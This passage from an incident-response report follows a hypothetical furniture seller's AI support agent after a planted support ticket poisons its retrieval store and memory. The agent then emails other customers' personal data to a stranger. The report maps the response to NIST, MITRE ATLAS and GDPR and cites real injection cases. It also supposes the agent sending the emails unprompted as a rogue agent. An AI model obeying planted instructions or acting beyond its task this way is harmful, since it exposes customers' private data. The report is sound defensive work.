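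Merging the forms wouldn't help with incidents that no law covers. Sidhu and colleagues note that high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A failed attack on an open-source project or an assistant that almost emailed the wrong file can reveal the same weakness as a serious reportable incident. At present, whether outsiders learn from such events depends mostly on whether the company discloses them.

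## How do the frameworks fit together on one incident?

Suppose a large online furniture seller in the EU has an AI support agent that handles 40,000 conversations a day. The firm rents the model. The agent has a retrieval store of help articles and past support tickets, a memory that carries over between sessions, and a tool for sending email, which it uses in about one conversation in ten.

At 09:00 on a Monday, a stranger's ticket enters the store. Below a complaint about a late sofa, the stranger has planted an instruction for the agent to email details of similar cases to the ticket's contact address and to remember to keep doing so. Over the next 24 hours, the agent retrieves the ticket in 1,200 conversations and sends the email in 18 of them (1.5%). Eleven of the emails contain another customer's name, home address and order, while the other seven contain only text from help articles.

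### From first alert to final report

| When | SP 800-61r3 | Evidence | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 08:40 | DE.CM-09 | Daily mail report: 17 emails from the agent to one outside address | Alert the on-call responder | Security analyst |
| Tue 08:50 | DE.AE-03 | Session identifiers link all 17 emails to conversations that retrieved the same ticket | Treat them as one event | Security analyst |
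| Tue 08:58 | DE.AE-08 | One email contains another customer's home address | Declare an incident | Incident commander |
| Tue 09:00 | RS.MA-03 | Data is leaving and the tool is still on | Classify as a data breach; don't wait to watch the attacker | Incident commander |
| Tue 09:06 | RS.MI-01 | An 18th email left at 08:55 | Switch off the email tool and keep the agent answering | Incident commander |
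| Tue 09:15 | RS.AN-07 | Memory, retrieval store, open sessions, logs | Disconnect the memory, then copy everything | AI engineer |
| Tue 11:30 | RS.AN-03 | 1,200 replays with the ticket give 20 bad emails; 1,200 without it give none | Name the ticket as the trigger | AI engineer |
| Tue 14:00 | RS.AN-08 | Search of all logs and memory for the ticket's text and address | Set the scope: 18 emails, 11 customers, 26 memory entries | AI engineer |
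| Tue 16:00 | RS.CO-02 | The 18 emails | Notify the data protection authority and the 11 customers | Legal lead |
| Wed 10:00 | RS.MI-02 | Tuesday's copies | Delete the ticket and the 26 entries; restrict the email tool and ticket searches | Incident commander |
| Wed 14:00 | RS.CO-03 | Redacted ticket, ATLAS identifiers | Warn the model's provider and other firms | Incident commander |
| Wed 16:00 | RS.MA-05 | No bad emails since Tuesday; clean-up finished | Begin recovery | Incident commander |
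| Thu | RC.RP-05 | 3,600 attack replays without a failure; checks of the new restrictions | Approve a staged restart | Head of customer support |
| Two weeks later | RC.RP-04 | Staff have reviewed every email the agent drafted | Restore automatic sending | Head of customer support |
| A week after that | RC.RP-06, ID.IM-03 | The full record | Close the recovery and issue the final report | Incident commander |

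The team has to open all 18 emails because a search for other customers' names could miss a breach. The recipient was a stranger, so if one of the seven harmless emails had contained the details of the customer in that conversation, it would have been a breach too.

The last column partly follows the sample responsibility chart in CoSAI's framework, which makes the incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and the legal team accountable for external communications. The chart covers only five activities and omits switching off a single tool, deleting memory and restarting the service. A firm that copied it would therefore have no named person for the three hardest decisions in this case. The head of customer support is a sensible choice for the restart, since Nelson and colleagues recommend confirming a successful restoration with the system's owner.

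Nelson and colleagues want the final report to cover the incident, the response and recovery, and the lessons. CoSAI recommends reviewing the incident within one to two weeks of resolution and deciding whether the cause was a design flaw, a badly implemented control, an operational failure or a novel attack. The furniture seller's system had two design flaws. It stored strangers' tickets alongside the company's own help articles, and it let the agent write to any address. It would be hard to call the attack novel, because MITRE already lists ticketing systems as a route for planted prompts.

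The report should also schedule a rehearsal. MITRE (2026) plans to release prompt-injection scripts that let the tester choose the model, so the firm could rerun them whenever its provider supplies a new one.

### Labelling the attack

The identifiers below come from the July 2026 release of ATLAS.

| What happened | Technique | Identifier | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger submitted instructions through the support form | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | AML.T0093 | Demonstrated |
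| The ticket entered the retrieval store | RAG Poisoning | AML.T0070 | Demonstrated |
| The agent read the ticket and obeyed it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | AML.T0051.001 | Demonstrated |
| The agent saved the instruction | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | AML.T0080.000 | Demonstrated |
| The agent collected other customers' tickets | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | AML.T0085.000 | Demonstrated |
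| The agent used its email tool | AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0053 | Demonstrated |
| The email took the data to the stranger | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0086 | Realized |
| Eleven customers lost control of their personal details | External Harms: User Harm | AML.T0048.003 | Realized |

The incident record should name the release, since MITRE edits entries between versions and changed the one for AML.T0053 as recently as 31 July.

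The team should not take ATLAS identifiers from CoSAI's case studies. The tables there are headed "MITRE ATLAS", but their codes, such as AT1070 for prompt injection, don't match the official ones. AT1081 stands for goal hijacking in one case study and a feedback-loop attack in another, so a provider that received that code from the furniture seller could not reliably look it up. The table for a breach at the bank Capital One uses ATT&CK numbers instead.

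Two related techniques affect the clean-up. With False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071), an attacker hides a fake document inside a real one. MITRE warns that nobody can then delete the fake directly, so the team should search the index for the planted text as well as the ticket number. With Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094), the agent acts only after a later event, such as the customer's next message, so the log of the conversation that first retrieved the ticket may show no sign of the attack.

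### Cause, harm and reporting clocks

MIT's taxonomy classifies the cause as human, intentional and after deployment. The harm is a loss of privacy for 11 people. Under the OECD's definition, the case is an incident rather than just a hazard because the disclosure breached their right to data protection. CoSAI's main list labels it "indirect prompt injection" and "data leakage", the same as the Slack leak.

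GDPR's 72-hour notification period starts no later than 08:58 on Tuesday, when the commander knew that personal data had leaked, so the notification is due by 08:58 on Friday. A cautious lawyer would count from the 08:40 alert. The firm should also tell the 11 customers, because someone deliberately obtained their home addresses.

The firm faces no other reporting deadline, because furniture retail is not one of NIS2's listed sectors and a support agent like this one isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. A bank in the same position would also have to check DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which CoSAI mentions without giving its deadlines. If the rented model carries systemic risk, its provider may have to consider whether the breach is a serious incident under the AI Act.

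### Switch off the email tool or the whole agent?

At 09:06 the commander knows that emails are leaving but not whether the agent is also showing customers' data in its chat replies. Nelson and colleagues leave the choice of containment action to the incident handlers. CoSAI recommends disabling an agent's tools, but its sample playbook for prompt injection bases the response on the source of the injected text. This attack fits all three sources in the playbook, because the ticket is user input, the agent retrieved it, and the 26 memory entries arguably belong to the agent's configuration. Only the configuration source would mean taking the whole agent offline.

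Taking the agent offline would leave staff with up to 40,000 conversations a day. Disabling only its email tool would leave them about 4,000 emails to write, which is unpleasant but possible. At the rate so far, each hour of delay means 0.75 more emails on average and a nearly 50% chance of exposing another customer.

A reasonable commander switches off the email tool at once, before knowing the cause, and then blocks the other ways data could leave. MITRE's entry on exfiltration through tools also covers creating documents and updating customer records. Another technique, LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), sends data out through an image that the user's browser loads automatically. The engineer should therefore disable any tool that can write to an outside party, block images and external links in replies, and stop the agent from retrieving past tickets. The agent can still answer from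 the help articles.

The commander should shut down the whole agent if a single reply shows another customer's data, or if the logs are too poor to tell whether one did. Handing conversations to staff after the shutdown is also risky. In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews got Lenovo's support chatbot to save malicious code in a chat history. When a human support agent opened the transcript, the code sent that person's session cookie to the researchers' server. An attacker could have used a valid cookie to log in as that person. The furniture seller's staff should therefore read the affected conversations as plain text.

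### Purge the memory or copy it first?

Until somebody deals with the 26 entries, the agent may obey the planted instruction even in conversations that never retrieve the ticket. CoSAI's table lists "Reset memory" as the first containment step for a model with memory, but it also calls for forensic copies before containment. CoSAI doesn't say which comes first when time is short. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between quick recovery and investigation, but that doesn't settle the order either.

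Purging first would destroy the best evidence of how far the instruction spread and which customers it might have affected. Copying first would preserve that evidence, but it would leave the instruction active for longer and put many customers' private details in a second place, where someone could steal them.

The firm can avoid most of this conflict by disconnecting the memory. This leaves the entries unchanged, and the agent can keep working, but customers have to repeat themselves. The engineer then copies the memory, records a hash of the copy, limits who can open it and sets a date for deleting it. If the memory can't be disconnected, the commander should pause the whole agent while the engineer makes the copy. Purging first makes sense only if data is still leaking and the firm can neither disconnect the memory nor pause the agent, which should be very rare.

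The team must also decide how much to delete. Nelson and colleagues recommend weighing timeliness, precision and reliability, for example when choosing between restoring only the affected files and restoring all of them. A search for the stranger's address finds the 26 entries but would miss any that the agent had reworded. The team should read every memory entry written during the 1,200 conversations, which is a day's work for a few people, and delete only the bad ones. If there were 100,000 entries, restoring Monday morning's backup would be better, even though customers would lose a day of saved preferences.

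### How many clean tests justify a restart?

Neither guide gives a number of tests, but a team can calculate a minimum from the failure rate in this case. The unrepaired agent misbehaves in 1.5% of conversations that retrieve the ticket, so it would pass 50 tests in a row 47% of the time, and a team that stopped there could easily approve it. Requiring 200 clean tests lowers that chance to 5%.

Two hundred tests would show only that the agent has probably improved. The firm can set a target by assuming that another hostile ticket reaches 1,200 conversations before anyone notices. For the firm to expect no more than one bad email, the attack can succeed in at most 1 in 1,200 conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes 3,600 tests without a bad email. Software can run them in an afternoon, using the real conversations from Monday, a simulated email tool and a differently worded ticket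 each time.

Each test should continue for at least one customer message after the agent's first answer, because the agent may not act on planted instructions until then. MITRE describes how researchers at SafeBreach planted instructions in a calendar invitation for Google's Gemini assistant. Gemini read the invitation when the user asked about upcoming events, but acted on the instructions only after the user's next reply, which could be as simple as "Thanks".

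The head of customer support should approve turning the email tool back on because of the two restrictions added on Wednesday. The tool now sends only to the address on the customer's own account, and the agent can retrieve only that customer's past tickets. Engineers can test both restrictions like any other code. Even 3,600 clean tests would not justify the restart on their own, because a real attacker will adapt. But a single failure should stop it, because it would mean that data can leak by a route nobody has found.

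### The same emails with no hostile ticket

Now suppose nobody planted anything. The address belongs to a customer who complained about a late sofa, and the agent sent that customer the same 18 emails unprompted.

| Entry | With the hostile ticket | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DE.AE-08, reason for declaring | A stranger obtained data without authority | The disclosure broke data protection law and company policy |
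| RS.AN-03, attacker | Whoever controls the address | Blank |
| RS.AN-03, cause | Planted text and an unrestricted tool | An unrestricted tool; the agent's reason is unknown |
| RS.AN-08, scope | 1,200 conversations since Monday 09:00 | No known starting point |
| RS.MI-02, items to delete | The ticket and 26 memory entries | Blank |
| ATLAS techniques | Eight | Blank |
| MIT cause | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
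| Harm | Loss of privacy for 11 people | Unchanged |
| CoSAI type | Indirect prompt injection | Rogue agentic AI |
| GDPR deadline | 72 hours | Unchanged |
| Clean tests needed to rule out an unrepaired agent | 200 | About 6,700 |

The first half-hour of the response hardly changes. The commander still declares an incident and switches off the email tool. The firm will probably still have to notify the authority, though it may have less reason to alert the 11 customers if the recipient confirms deleting the emails.

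The investigation is much harder without a hostile ticket, because the team doesn't know when the trouble began or which conversations to check. The fault could date from the last change to the system prompt, the last model update or the agent's first day, so the team has to search every email the agent has ever sent.

Testing also becomes impractical, because the testers have no ticket to replay. They can only run ordinary conversations, of which 18 in 40,000 went wrong. They would need about 6,700 clean conversations to show that the agent no longer fails at that rate, and 120,000, or three days' traffic, to show that it would send no more than one bad email a day. The firm therefore has to rely even more on restricting the email tool.

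The team shouldn't settle on "no attacker" too quickly. CoSAI's example of a rogue agent is one that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". That closely resembles the SafeBreach demonstration, in which planted instructions could also control windows and lights in the user's home. An agent that seems to be acting on its own may be carrying out an instruction it read earlier. The record should state "no attacker found" and list the places the team searched, because a blank field could also mean that nobody looked.

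### A real incident with an AI email tool

MITRE still grades three of these techniques as Demonstrated, not Realized: planting a prompt through a public form, poisoning a retrieval store and injecting a prompt indirectly. The best real-world check on the timeline is therefore an attack that had the same result but used a different entry point.

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported a malicious package called postmark-mcp, which let AI agents send email through the email delivery service Postmark. Its publisher was impersonating Postmark. The early versions were legitimate, but once the package had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released a version that blind-copied every email to their own address.

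Most of the furniture seller's timeline would suit a victim of this attack, who would still switch off the tool, preserve the logs, work out whose data had leaked and notify the authority. The case also supports starting from the mail report. The package added the blind copy itself, so the agent's record of the tool call would probably show only the intended recipient, and a team that relied on the agent's logs could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

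The differences mostly make the real incident simpler to handle but larger. The package copied every email, so at the furniture seller's volume the attacker would have received about 4,000 a day instead of 18. The commander would have no reason to keep the tool running or purge the memory. Replacing the package would remove the cause, and a few test emails would show whether the blind copies had stopped.

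The closest match for the method of attack is an exercise from June 2025. Researchers at the security company Zenity built a customer service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one at the consulting firm McKinsey, and emailed prompt injections to the inbox it monitored. The prompts made the agent retrieve private customer data from its retrieval store and customer records, then send it out with its email tool. Microsoft fixed the problem and the researchers' prompts no longer work, although MITRE warns that other prompts might. The injected text went straight to the agent instead of being stored first, and there were no real customers to notify.

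Before stealing anything, Zenity's researchers also used prompt injections to find out what information and tools the agent had, a step that the invented timeline leaves out. ATLAS lists this technique as Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084). The furniture seller should search its logs for similar prompts too, because they may reveal other accounts the attacker used and other tickets that the agent has not yet retrieved.
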